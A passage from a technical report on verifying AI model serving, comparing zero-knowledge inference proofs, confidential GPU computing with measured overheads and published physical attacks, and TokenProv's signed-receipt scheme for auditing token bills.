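If the provider had claimed a total of 18, with halves of 8 and 10, the auditor would expect the next total to be 16 instead of 12. The provider would have to lie again in each round, and the last number would not match the commitment. Each round halves the list, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In practice, the provider gets each r by hashing everything it has stated so far, so anyone can check the finished proof later without questioning the provider live.

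Sumcheck suits matrix multiplication because every entry in the result is a sum of products. It suits other steps less well. Softmax turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which requires exponentials and division. Normalization, which keeps numbers at a similar scale from layer to layer, requires a square root. For these steps, the provider typically uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. The computation this takes grows with the number of values the provider looks up.

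In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system discussed below, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters processing 512 tokens. The matrix multiplications that use the model's weights took only 4.1–6.0 seconds in total. Normalization took about half as long, 2.6–3.1 seconds, although it involves thousands of times less arithmetic.

Softmax also takes more work to prove as the text gets longer, because the model scores each token against all the earlier ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that took 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens each and 398 seconds for a single text of the same total length, 16,384 tokens.

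### A whole-number copy of the model

The equations must hold exactly, but floating-point arithmetic can give different results from one run to the next. Most systems therefore prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers.

These whole numbers wrap around at a large prime. If they wrapped at 7, for example, 9 and 2 would count as the same number, and a provider could fraudulently report one in place of the other. Earlier systems avoided this by using numbers about 256 bits long, but each multiplication then takes many machine operations. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, so every number fits in 32 bits, and includes checks that no total wraps around.

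GPUs are not designed for either approach. Their fastest circuits multiply matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that until very recently, provers left those circuits unused and ran almost entirely on the GPU's ordinary integer units. *IMMACULATE* separately objects that even running a whole-number model is inefficient on modern GPUs.

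The whole-number model also gives different answers. Solberg compared Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B with the BF16 original on Wikipedia text, and their top choices for the next token matched only 86.3% of the time. The whole-number version need not be much worse, since Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But because the answers differ, a provider that served the BF16 model often couldn't prove an honest answer, so it has to serve the whole-number version to any client who might want a proof.

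Song designed FlashProve-Next to avoid this problem. It checks the provider's ordinary floating-point run, allows for rounding in each operation, and proves only a random sample of the operations behind each answer. Proving an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, still took about 570 seconds, or 103 times as long as generating it. With the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass the check.

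### From zkLLM to FlashProve

In 2024, zkLLM became the first system to make such proofs possible for fairly large language models. It proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on a single A100 GPU. One pass produces only one new token, so a long answer would have needed many proofs. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took 21.8 seconds on a CPU server to produce a proof for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

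Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once. The table shows four from 2026. The figures for Sable come from Solberg, those for Attestable and DeepProve from Xia and colleagues, and those for FlashProve from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Time to verify | Hardware |
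|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s | One H100 GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | 4.6–8.3 MB | Not listed | One H100 GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB | 19 s | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 1.4 | Not listed | 1–3.7 s | CPU server |

The first three are closer than they look, because Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token, although some of that difference comes from a newer GPU. Attestable, a start-up, announced its system in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company describes its speeds as alpha results and limits texts to 16,000 tokens.

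The proofs also cover different things. A Sable proof covers every token of the answer, the random choices behind them and the decision to stop. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the model's top choice after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of an answer to a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and an answer that the provider cuts short still passes.

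But Sable, unlike FlashProve, does not keep the weights secret. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is suitable only for open models. An auditor with a GPU can check an open model's answers with far less computation by rerunning the model. Sable is therefore mainly useful to auditors who have no GPU or who need evidence that will convince other people.

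### Seventy-two times the work

FlashProve provides the most useful comparison with a commercial service, because Anthropic and its collaborators measured it against vLLM running the same model in FP8 on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing, and 94 times at the heaviest load. A 1,024-token request takes 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 9.3 seconds of GPU time to prove, so ordinary processing must take about 0.13 seconds:

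9.3 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 72

For a provider with a million such requests a day, generating the proofs would take about 108 H100s running around the clock, compared with one or two for answering the requests.

Sable's ratio is lower, at 41 to 50, but Solberg compared it with a serving program written for Sable's own whole-number model. Commercial software might be faster, which would raise the ratio.

Both comparisons mostly measure how fast a model reads text. *DiFR* suggests that models read text three to five times as fast as they generate it. A proof takes about the same amount of computation whether the client or the model wrote the text, so FlashProve's ratio might fall to between 14 and 24 for a short prompt with a long answer.

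To prove every request while adding no more than 10% to its computing, a provider would need the ratio to fall from 72 to 0.1, a 720-fold improvement. A provider willing to double its computing would still need a 72-fold improvement. If the next two years brought as much progress as the two since zkLLM, the ratio would fall to between 1 and 2.

Reducing Sable's overhead much further would probably require a different design. Sable has to rebuild each layer's intermediate results three times because it can't keep them all in memory. For a text of 4,096 tokens, this takes about eight seconds, more than four times as long as ordinary inference. Sable would therefore be too expensive to use on every request even if the cryptography took no time.

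### Proofs of fine-tuning

Proving fine-tuning takes even more computation, because the proof must also cover the gradients and the changes to the weights. VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Xia and colleagues report that each training step takes 122–249 seconds to prove for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving one step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80 GB GPU only because VeriLoRA handles one layer at a time.

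Proving fine-tuning takes much less computation when it is restricted to LoRA, because the provider can commit to the original weights once and reuse that commitment at every step. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights at each step, so the provider would have to commit to billions of new numbers every time. Jin and colleagues say they limited VeriLoRA to small adapters because of the computation that proving requires.

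The 300,000-example job used to illustrate AFTUNE would take 18,750 steps. Even with LoRA, proving them all would take 26 to 54 days on one GPU if each step took as long to prove as in VeriLoRA's tests. VFT, another LoRA system, takes 16.8–31.2 seconds per step with two to four GPUs, so the total would be four to seven days. AFTUNE's seven spot checks take less than six minutes of enclave time, but give a much weaker guarantee.

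*zkLLMPoT* proves the result of training instead of the steps. The provider commits to the finished model and proves how well it predicts text the auditor chooses. The proof takes about 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, regardless of how long the training lasted. This could expose a provider that did too little training, but it could not reveal a backdoor unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger phrase.

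### Where the cost is acceptable

Solberg estimates that a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU rates. That is already a small cost for an answer involved in a disputed medical or legal decision, but proving a million requests of that length a day would cost a service $64,000 daily. A provider could instead prove only a sample, as *IMMACULATE* proposes. One H100 could produce 3,000 FlashProve proofs in under eight hours.

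Clients also have to download and check the proofs. A FlashProve proof is thousands of times larger than the text it covers, and checking it takes longer than most people would wait for an answer. A company that made 1,000 requests a day and checked them all would download almost 19 GB and use nearly six hours of processing time on a single CPU thread each day.

Proofs are most useful when the weights are secret and the people checking do not trust each other or the same chip maker. For example, an outside evaluator who has tested a closed model for dangerous abilities may want to know that clients are getting the same model. A few proofs on randomly chosen requests could provide good evidence of this, and the evaluator could pass them to a regulator to check independently.

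Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also suggests using proofs for internal security and for verifying compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Proofs would be only part of the evidence of compliance, because a proof that one computation took place cannot rule out another that the developer hid.

For high-stakes uses, the software that checks the proofs has to be correct too. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the faster everyday verifier on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team still does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The team's Lean work does not cover the program that produces the proofs, but this matters less because a sound verifier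 would reject a false proof from any program.

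## Running the whole model in confidential hardware: measurements on H100 and B200 chips

A provider can run the whole model inside confidential hardware and give clients a statement of what it loaded, signed by the chips. This takes far less computing than proving each answer with a zero-knowledge proof. On well-configured Nvidia B200 chips, it reduces throughput by about 1–3%. It also keeps the operator from reading clients' prompts, which recording, rerunning or proving the computation does not do.

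The client checks which software is running instead of recomputing its answers, so rounding differences don't matter here. If that software accepts only the agreed model and counts the tokens itself, a check at start-up can cover the model, its precision and the bill for every later request. But clients have to trust the chip makers, and attacks published in 2025 and 2026 show that they also have to trust anyone with physical access to the machine.

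### What the chips encrypt

A GPU can't protect a service by itself, because a CPU has to send it data and commands. The provider therefore runs the serving software in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the host's operator doesn't have. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell, which includes the B200.

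The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how data reach the GPU through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that anyone controlling the host can read. The virtual machine encrypts the data before putting them there, and the GPU copies and decrypts them. Results return the same way. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret key when the GPU starts. Each message carries a tag that exposes any change to it, and both sides count the messages so that an attacker can't record one and send it again.

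Commands also need protection, so the CPU uses an encrypted channel to send each instruction to run a kernel to a control processor on the GPU.

Large models also need several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links called NVLink. Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 encrypt this traffic, but Hopper GPUs such as the H100 do not. A provider can put eight H100s in one confidential virtual machine, but anyone who manages to tap the links can read the data passing between them.

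Inside the GPU, the data are unencrypted because the chip must calculate with them. The GPU blocks outside access to its memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. Nvidia does not promise to stop an attacker who opens the package and probes it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research and Ohio State University examined the H100's protections in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Most of the design is secret, so they reconstructed it from patents and messages they intercepted between Nvidia's software and the chip. An auditor who relies on the GPU therefore relies on firmware that few people outside Nvidia can inspect.

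### Checking the CPU and the GPU

The evidence consists of two signed statements. The CPU's statement contains hashes of the software the virtual machine loaded at launch. The GPU's statement shows that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia chip, in confidential mode, running particular firmware. The GPU signs its statement with a private key that Nvidia builds into each chip during manufacture.

A verifier compares both statements with a list of approved values. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a service the company runs to do this. After the check succeeds, the model's owner can send the virtual machine the key that decrypts the weights. The owner can therefore run the model on another company's machines without showing that company the weights.

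Neither statement necessarily identifies the model. To prove which model it is running, the serving software must hash the weights and load them only if the hash matches the agreed one. The CPU's statement then shows that software with this check is running. The client also needs to know that its encrypted connection ends inside the same virtual machine, which the software can show by including its public key in the statement.

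This requires the client, or someone it trusts, to examine the software. The provider must also publish new approved values whenever it updates the software. Errors in the software can expose data even if the hardware works perfectly.

Attestation can fail even when nobody has tampered with the GPU. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that its repair procedure for some Hopper GPUs permanently switches off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements in the GPU's statement and can make attestation fail with certain driver versions. A provider with thousands of GPUs needs staff who can tell such a failure from tampering, and clients who will accept the explanation.

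### One H100 on Google Cloud

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (July 2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, a Mozilla company, measured the performance a provider might get on a rented machine. They ran two open models with confidential mode on and off, using a Google Cloud machine type that has one H100.

In their first test, they sent requests at a fixed rate.

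| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent per second | 10 | 5 |
| Increase in average response time | 21% | 27% |
| Increase in average wait for the first token | 22% | 28% |
| Tokens per second, normal mode | 1,459 | 994 |
| Tokens per second, confidential mode | 1,239 | 820 |

The median delays were similar, at 20–21% for Mistral-7B and 29–30% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Wang and colleagues report throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they calculated these percentages relative to the lower throughput in confidential mode. Relative to normal throughput, the drops are 15% and 17%. The higher percentages show how many more machines a provider would need to produce the same number of tokens.

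Clients of a well-run service would probably notice smaller delays than these. In the second test, the machine finished at most 1.54 Mistral requests a second, so sending it 10 a second must have overloaded it. According to the units in the benchmark's output, the average request waited 280 seconds for its first token in normal mode and 341 seconds in confidential mode, mostly in the queue. When a server is this overloaded, even a modest loss of throughput makes every queued request wait longer.

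For the second test, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, sending a new one whenever one finished. Median response times were 12–16% longer in confidential mode for Mistral-7B and about 9% longer for Qwen3-30B-A3B, apart from one unusual result. With 32 Qwen requests in progress, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode.

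This happened because the confidential server reached its limit sooner. It finished 0.84 requests a second with 32 in progress, and adding more did not raise that rate. The normal server's rate kept rising until it had about 40 in progress and finished 1.01 a second. A provider that measured the overhead only during quiet hours could therefore buy too few machines for busy hours. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity and then testing each model.

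Other researchers have measured smaller losses on similar chips. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that confidential mode reduced an H100's throughput by 4–8%, and by less as batches and prompts grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the H200, a later Hopper chip. Wang and colleagues did not measure how long each step took on their machine, so their results can't explain the difference. The B200 measurements suggest that serving software could account for much of it.

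### Two software set-ups, two very different results

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have a commercial reason to want low figures. But their comparison is well controlled. They used one host with eight B200s, and within each pair of runs they kept the same disks, model files and GPUs and changed only the GPU's confidential setting and the type of virtual machine. They also restarted the system before each run, because programs left over from earlier tests had once made a 2% loss look like 16%.

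| Model and serving software | GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 | 34–39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, standard vLLM | 1 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | 1 | 1.2% (median of ten text lengths) |
| MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |

To serve the same clients, a provider would need 64% more GPUs if it lost 39% of its throughput and 3% more if it lost 3%.

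Most of the 34–39% loss comes from how SGLang copies each chosen token to the CPU. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token during the copy. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the bounce buffer and the scheduler has to wait for it, so the GPU sits idle after every step. GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57% at the highest load tested. Moving the copy to a separate CPU thread let the GPU keep working and removed nearly all of the loss.

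In June 2026, the standard versions of SGLang and vLLM did not yet include this fix. A provider that turned on confidential mode without adding it would probably have seen the higher losses and might have concluded that the hardware was too slow.

Nvidia's own benchmark of its newer B300 chips also shows low losses. Nvidia tested a large Qwen model at seven load levels with two prompt lengths, using SGLang with similar changes. Throughput fell by 1.0–7.5%, with an average loss of 3.9% across the 14 results. Nvidia says the chips deliver up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the results reached that level.

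### Twelve microseconds per command

Encrypting commands slows a model down because running it takes so many of them. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one kernel to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. The added delay of about 12 microseconds is the same for large and small kernels, so it matters most when the GPU has little work to do between commands, as when it generates tokens for only a few clients.

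To see how these delays add up, they wrote a small program that imitates a model generating one token for each of eight clients. It has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus a final multiplication that scores the possible next tokens. That makes 181 submissions per step, so the expected delay is

181 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

They then ran the program in two ways. In eager mode, the CPU submits every kernel separately. With a CUDA graph, the GPU stores the whole sequence in advance and the CPU starts it with a single submission.

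| | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager mode | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41× |
| Whole step in one CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04× |

The graph almost eliminates the slowdown, which is strong evidence that the separate submissions cause it and that the GPU's calculations are no slower. But the eager run took 3.7 milliseconds longer in confidential mode, and the 12-microsecond figure explains only 2.2 milliseconds of that. The other 1.5 milliseconds, or 40% of the delay, remain unexplained.

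Lost overlap could account for part of this. In normal mode, the CPU prepares the next commands while the GPU is still calculating, so most of the submission time doesn't lengthen the step. If confidential mode prevented this completely and the GPU sat idle during every submission, the step would take 2.5 milliseconds of calculation plus 181 × 15.7 microseconds of submissions, or about 5.3 milliseconds, which is still a millisecond less than the measured time.

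The estimate was more accurate for a real run of vLLM, which splits its graph at every attention layer and so still makes about 185 submissions per step. The predicted delay was about 2.3 milliseconds, and the measured delay was 2.28. However, the delay per submission rose to about 31 microseconds when eight GPUs shared a confidential virtual machine, so Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds as a minimum. They do not explain why the delay rises with the number of GPUs. The figure helps explain why fewer submissions help, but a provider would have to test its own software to learn its actual delay.

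### The cost of encrypted links

Once a provider has fixed the software, most of the remaining overhead comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. This overhead depends on the amount of data, so handling more requests at once doesn't remove it. On four B200s, encryption slowed direct transfers by 11–18%. In two common operations that combine or exchange results among all the GPUs, the measured speeds fell by 16% and 13%, although the paper gives both losses as about 10%. Very short messages took about four times as long, 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

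Confidential mode's effect on a service depends on how much time the GPUs spend exchanging data. When the provider splits each layer across several GPUs, the GPUs must combine their partial results at every layer. These exchanges are large when the model reads a prompt and small when it generates an answer, so the loss is greatest for short answers to long prompts. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs and 1,024-token prompts, the loss was 14% for 256-token answers and about 3% for 2,048-token answers. Confidential mode would therefore suit a reasoning model that writes thousands of hidden tokens, but not a service that sorts emails into categories.

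A provider can also reduce the traffic by dividing the model differently. When Asad and Grunseid split MiniMax-M2.7's attention calculations between GPUs, the loss from confidential mode grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a Qwen model whose attention calculations they did not split, the loss shrank from 11% to 2%. They also found that MiniMax-M2.7 produced 94% as many tokens on four GPUs as on eight, with half the confidential overhead. A provider with similar results could save money by using fewer GPUs per copy of the model, with or without confidential mode.

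Training involves more traffic between GPUs, and exchanging results caused the 10–13% slowdown on eight B200s. The slowdown rose to 24% in one run that used FP8, because this 8-bit format speeds up the calculations but not the encrypted exchanges, which then take up more of each step. The usual 10–13% is still near the low end of the 11–36% that Jin and colleagues measured for recording language-model training with AFTUNE, and confidential GPUs don't produce terabytes of records that need storing. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tests used different models and machines.

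Confidential mode reserves only 0.7 GB of a B200's 183 GB of memory and does not increase power use. The GPU sometimes draws less power, but only because it is waiting.

### Starting up, spreading out and finding faults

Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting a confidential virtual machine takes. NVIDIA says attestation normally happens only once, at start-up, so the delay hardly matters for a machine that runs the same model for weeks, but it matters more for a provider that often starts and stops machines as demand changes.

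Loading the model also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid give two speeds for copying data to a GPU through the encrypted path, 10 and 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 GB per second in normal mode. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB, so copying it would take 14 to 40 seconds instead of less than three. A provider that offers hundreds of rarely used models and loads each one on demand would have this delay on many requests.

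No measurements cover traffic between hosts either. The largest models can need more GPUs than one host contains, and many providers process prompts on some machines and generate answers on others. Normally, a network card can copy data straight from a GPU's memory. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the CPU and its bounce buffers at each end. The published losses of 1–3% therefore don't apply to services that span several hosts, where losses could be much higher.

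Newer hardware should help by supporting TDISP, a standard that lets a GPU or network card exchange encrypted data directly with a confidential virtual machine, without bounce buffers. Blackwell GPUs can use TDISP with compatible CPUs and software, but Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet support it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the company's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential mode to a whole rack with almost no loss of speed.

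Confidential mode also removes some of the tools engineers use to find faults. It disables performance counters, which show what a GPU is doing from moment to moment, because they could help an attacker work out what data the GPU is processing. It also disables detailed timers and profilers. One standard timer can return negative times. Serving programs use that timer to pick the fastest version of each kernel, so they may pick a slow one. The modified software uses a different clock.

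Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a development mode that keeps the encryption but restores the counters. Engineers can use it to reproduce a fault with test data, but using it on a live service would weaken the protection. A fault that occurs only with real clients' prompts may therefore take much longer to find.

### Renting a confidential GPU

Providers can rent these machines from cloud companies. Microsoft Azure was the first cloud to offer confidential virtual machines with H100s, according to Su's *Now in General Availability*. Azure's machines combine the H100 with AMD processors, as Jehudi (2024) explains in *Ubuntu powers Azure's confidential AI offering*. Google Cloud's version, which Wang and colleagues tested, uses Intel processors and has one H100 per machine. Several commercial AI services already run on confidential hardware.

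The direct surcharge can be small. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a fee for processors and memory on top of the normal price. For one of Google's container services, the fee is 0.65 cents an hour per processor and 0.07 cents an hour per gigabyte of memory. At those rates, a machine like the one Wang and colleagues used, with 26 virtual processors and 234 GB of memory, would cost an extra 33 cents an hour.

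Lost throughput can cost more than the surcharge. If the machine normally rents for $5 an hour, the 33-cent surcharge adds about 7%. If confidential mode also reduces throughput by 2%, each token costs 9% more. With the losses Wang and colleagues measured at a fixed request rate, each token costs 26–29% more. The provider's choice of software and GPU could therefore affect the cost per token more than the surcharge does.

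### Attacks by someone with access to the machine

Researchers showed in 2025 that physical access to a server can defeat these protections. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that reads the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while an earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

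The attack exploits how server processors encrypt memory. To encrypt large amounts of memory quickly, they turn the same data at the same location into the same ciphertext every time. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats, and these patterns can reveal secrets. Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that an up-to-date Intel machine uses for attestation. With that key, they could sign false statements about any software on any computer, and the statements passed Intel's checks.

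Without breaking the GPU, the researchers presented a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as if it came from their own. In one demonstration, a chat program running with no protection passed the checks for Nvidia's confidential mode. A provider that did this could read every prompt and serve any model it chose, and its clients' software would report no problem.

The chip makers mostly replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel's announcement about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that AMD plans no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it cannot change the memory encryption in its current processors with an update, so owners would have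 to wait for new chips.

Nvidia's position is harder to reconcile with the attack because its August 2025 white paper lists protection against devices that tap a server's memory lines as a goal of confidential mode. But the CPU encrypts that memory, and CPU makers exclude this attack from the threats they defend against. A client who read only Nvidia's white paper could expect protection that no company involved promises.

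AMD declined to act on another physical attack, described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 that the company released as an extra precaution for a flaw that also required physical access.

Some attacks need only control of the host's software. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud operator read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines on AMD servers and forge their attestations (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The following month, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described how software can extract the secret from which the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP derive their attestation keys. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with updates, but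 clients then have to reject machines without the updates.

### When the operator is the suspect

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for the customers Intel and AMD had in mind. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company mainly worries about hackers, other customers and the occasional dishonest administrator. The cloud company guards the building, and few of its staff can reach any particular machine.

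An audit of an AI provider reverses this situation if the provider owns its machines. The client wants evidence because it does not fully trust the provider, yet the provider controls the building, employs the technicians and can take as long as it likes. It would need to extract a key from only one processor, because it could then use that key to sign false statements for all its other machines. The $1,000 of equipment costs far less than the provider could save by serving a cheaper model to millions of clients.

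The fraud would still be risky for a large company, because several employees would probably know about it and any of them could report it. The risk would be lower for an anonymous seller on a network that anyone can join, which is where Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of their attacks. A large company's client is therefore still relying partly on the company's reputation, as it did before it asked for evidence.

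Clients are better protected when the provider rents its machines from a separate cloud company. The provider then has no physical access, and the cloud company gains little from helping it cheat. But clients need proof that the machine is in the cloud company's building, because ordinary attestation shows that a processor is genuine but not who has it.

The largest clouds differ in how well they can prove this, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, which builds a blockchain using confidential hardware. The post explains that the attestation for an ordinary confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud contains no signature from Google, so someone could run Google's published firmware on a computer at home and produce an attestation that looked the same. Azure adds its own signature, but a layer of Microsoft software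 sits between the client's code and the processor. Microsoft has published that layer's source code, but outsiders can't confirm that it matches the program that is running.

Intel has designed a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a data centre's operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Its tools were not yet available when the post appeared. Clients could also accept only listed processors in buildings they trust, a check that some blockchain networks are introducing. Neither measure helps if the company vouching for the building is the provider under suspicion, so an outside firm would have to run the machines or at least control access to them.

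Sending the same request to several operators, as in Verde, helps expose false answers but makes confidentiality harder to guarantee, because each additional operator might leak the prompt.

If a processor's security turns out to have been broken, the consequences are also worse than with AFTUNE, which keeps a record that the client can check again in a repaired enclave. A confidential GPU normally leaves only a statement signed when the service started. If clients learn that someone could have forged that statement, they cannot find out which model answered them in the meantime or who read their prompts.

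## Checking the bill: TokenProv

Software inside confidential hardware can count a model's tokens as they appear, but many clients buy from a broker, or gateway, rather than from the company that runs the model. The broker chooses a provider for each request, passes on the answer and sends the bill. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* introduced TokenProv in November 2026 to let an auditor check such a bill against records that each company involved has signed. TokenProv added little work in tests, but those tests relied on the provider to count its own tokens honestly.

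### What goes into a bill

A single request can lead to many model calls. An agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a task in steps) may call the model to write a draft, call it again to check the draft, and repeat any call that fails. The client sees only the final answer and a billing total.

Some tokens also cost more than others. *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives a worked example with 2,500 input tokens, of which 2,000 are cached. The service processed those 2,000 for an earlier prompt and sells them at a discount. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the regular price, the input costs as much as 700 regular tokens. A provider that ignored the discount would charge the regular price for all 2,500, and the answer would look the same. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the regular input price for writing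 a prompt to the cache.

Hidden reasoning is even harder to check. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, each step of a conversation carries over the earlier input and output but drops the reasoning, so later prompts don't show how long it was. Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the number of reasoning tokens, but only 20–29% of the predictions came within 25% of the true figure.

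In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked what ten commercial gateways charged for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They multiplied each gateway's reported token counts by its published prices. Eight bills matched the result, and the other two were 7.6% and 62.8% higher.

A matching bill can still contain a wrong token count. One of the eight gateways reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI's own service did in the same test, though its answers may really have been longer. Seven of the ten gateways reported no cached input, while OpenAI's service reported almost half of its input as cached. A gateway might report none because it spreads requests across several servers and misses the cache, or because it keeps the caching discount for itself.

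### A wrong bill made of genuine receipts

Suppose a client's request leads to two calls, and the provider signs a receipt for each, one for 2 cents and one for 5. The broker lists the 5-cent receipt twice and leaves out the 2-cent one. Both lines on the bill carry a genuine signature and add up to the 10 cents charged, but the client owes only 7.

A careful client might notice the repeated line. The broker could then replace the cheaper receipt with a genuine one from another client's request. To detect this, the client needs to know which calls the provider accepted for its own request, and the bill doesn't contain that information.

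### From authorization to settlement

In TokenProv, the client first signs an authorization for each request. The authorization lists the permitted models and providers, the pricing rules, and limits on tokens, retries and total spending. It also includes a hash of the client's input.

The harness, the software that runs the agent, gives every call its own number. A retry gets a new number and a link to the failed call. When the harness passes a call to the broker, both sign a record of the handoff. The broker and the provider then sign a second record, which fixes the model, the caching rules and the price before the model runs. The second record also contains a hash of the first, so the broker can't later attach it to another call.

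Both parties to a handoff keep a copy. If the broker leaves a call off the bill, the provider can send its copy straight to the auditor.

The auditor then matches receipts to accepted calls. If N(c) is the number of receipts on the bill for call c, the bill passes only if

N(c) = 1 for every call the provider accepted, and N(c) = 0 for every other call

In the example above, the cheap call has no receipt and the expensive one has two, so the bill fails the check for both calls. A call that the provider accepts needs a receipt even if it later fails, although the agreed rules may set the price of a failed call to zero.

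Finally, the auditor checks that the usage and the charge on each receipt belong to the same execution. The receipt lists separate counts for newly processed input, cached input, tokens written to the cache, reasoning and visible output. The provider must show that these counts came from running the agreed model on the accepted input. If it reports cached tokens, it must also show that an earlier verified call left them in the cache. It can show both with confidential hardware and attestation, or with a zero-knowledge proof. The auditor recalculates every charge, adds any permitted fees and compares the total with the client's bill.

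### A small delay, measured on noisy servers

The researchers tested TokenProv with five models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each request consisted of eight calls in a row, each with 2,048 input tokens and up to 256 output tokens. Throughput with TokenProv was 94.4–107.4% of throughput without it.

TokenProv can't make a model faster, so the figures above 100% must come from other differences between runs. Requests to Phi-3-mini, for instance, took 105 seconds on average without TokenProv and 96 seconds with it. For another model, the delay averaged 9% but reached 43% in one of the three rounds. The measurements are too noisy to rule out a slowdown of a few percent.

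The direct timings are more useful. TokenProv's own work took 54–66 milliseconds per request while the client waited, or about 7–8 milliseconds per call. That was less than 0.4% of the total time for every model. For the smallest model, storing the records and auditing the request brought TokenProv's total to 152 milliseconds.

However, these requests were slow. The smallest model took about 19 seconds for eight short calls, partly because the researchers used a general-purpose library instead of a dedicated serving program such as vLLM. If a faster service finished in four seconds, 60 milliseconds would be 1.5% of that time. The harness, broker and provider also shared one server and a local ledger, so the timings exclude the delay of sending records between companies.

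The records took up about 140 KB per request. A service with a million such requests a day would store roughly 140 GB daily, a modest amount for a provider of that size.

### What the proofs leave out

All the throughput figures come from tests in which the provider only signed its receipts. A signature prevents the broker from changing the provider's count and the provider from denying it later, but it is not evidence that the count is true.

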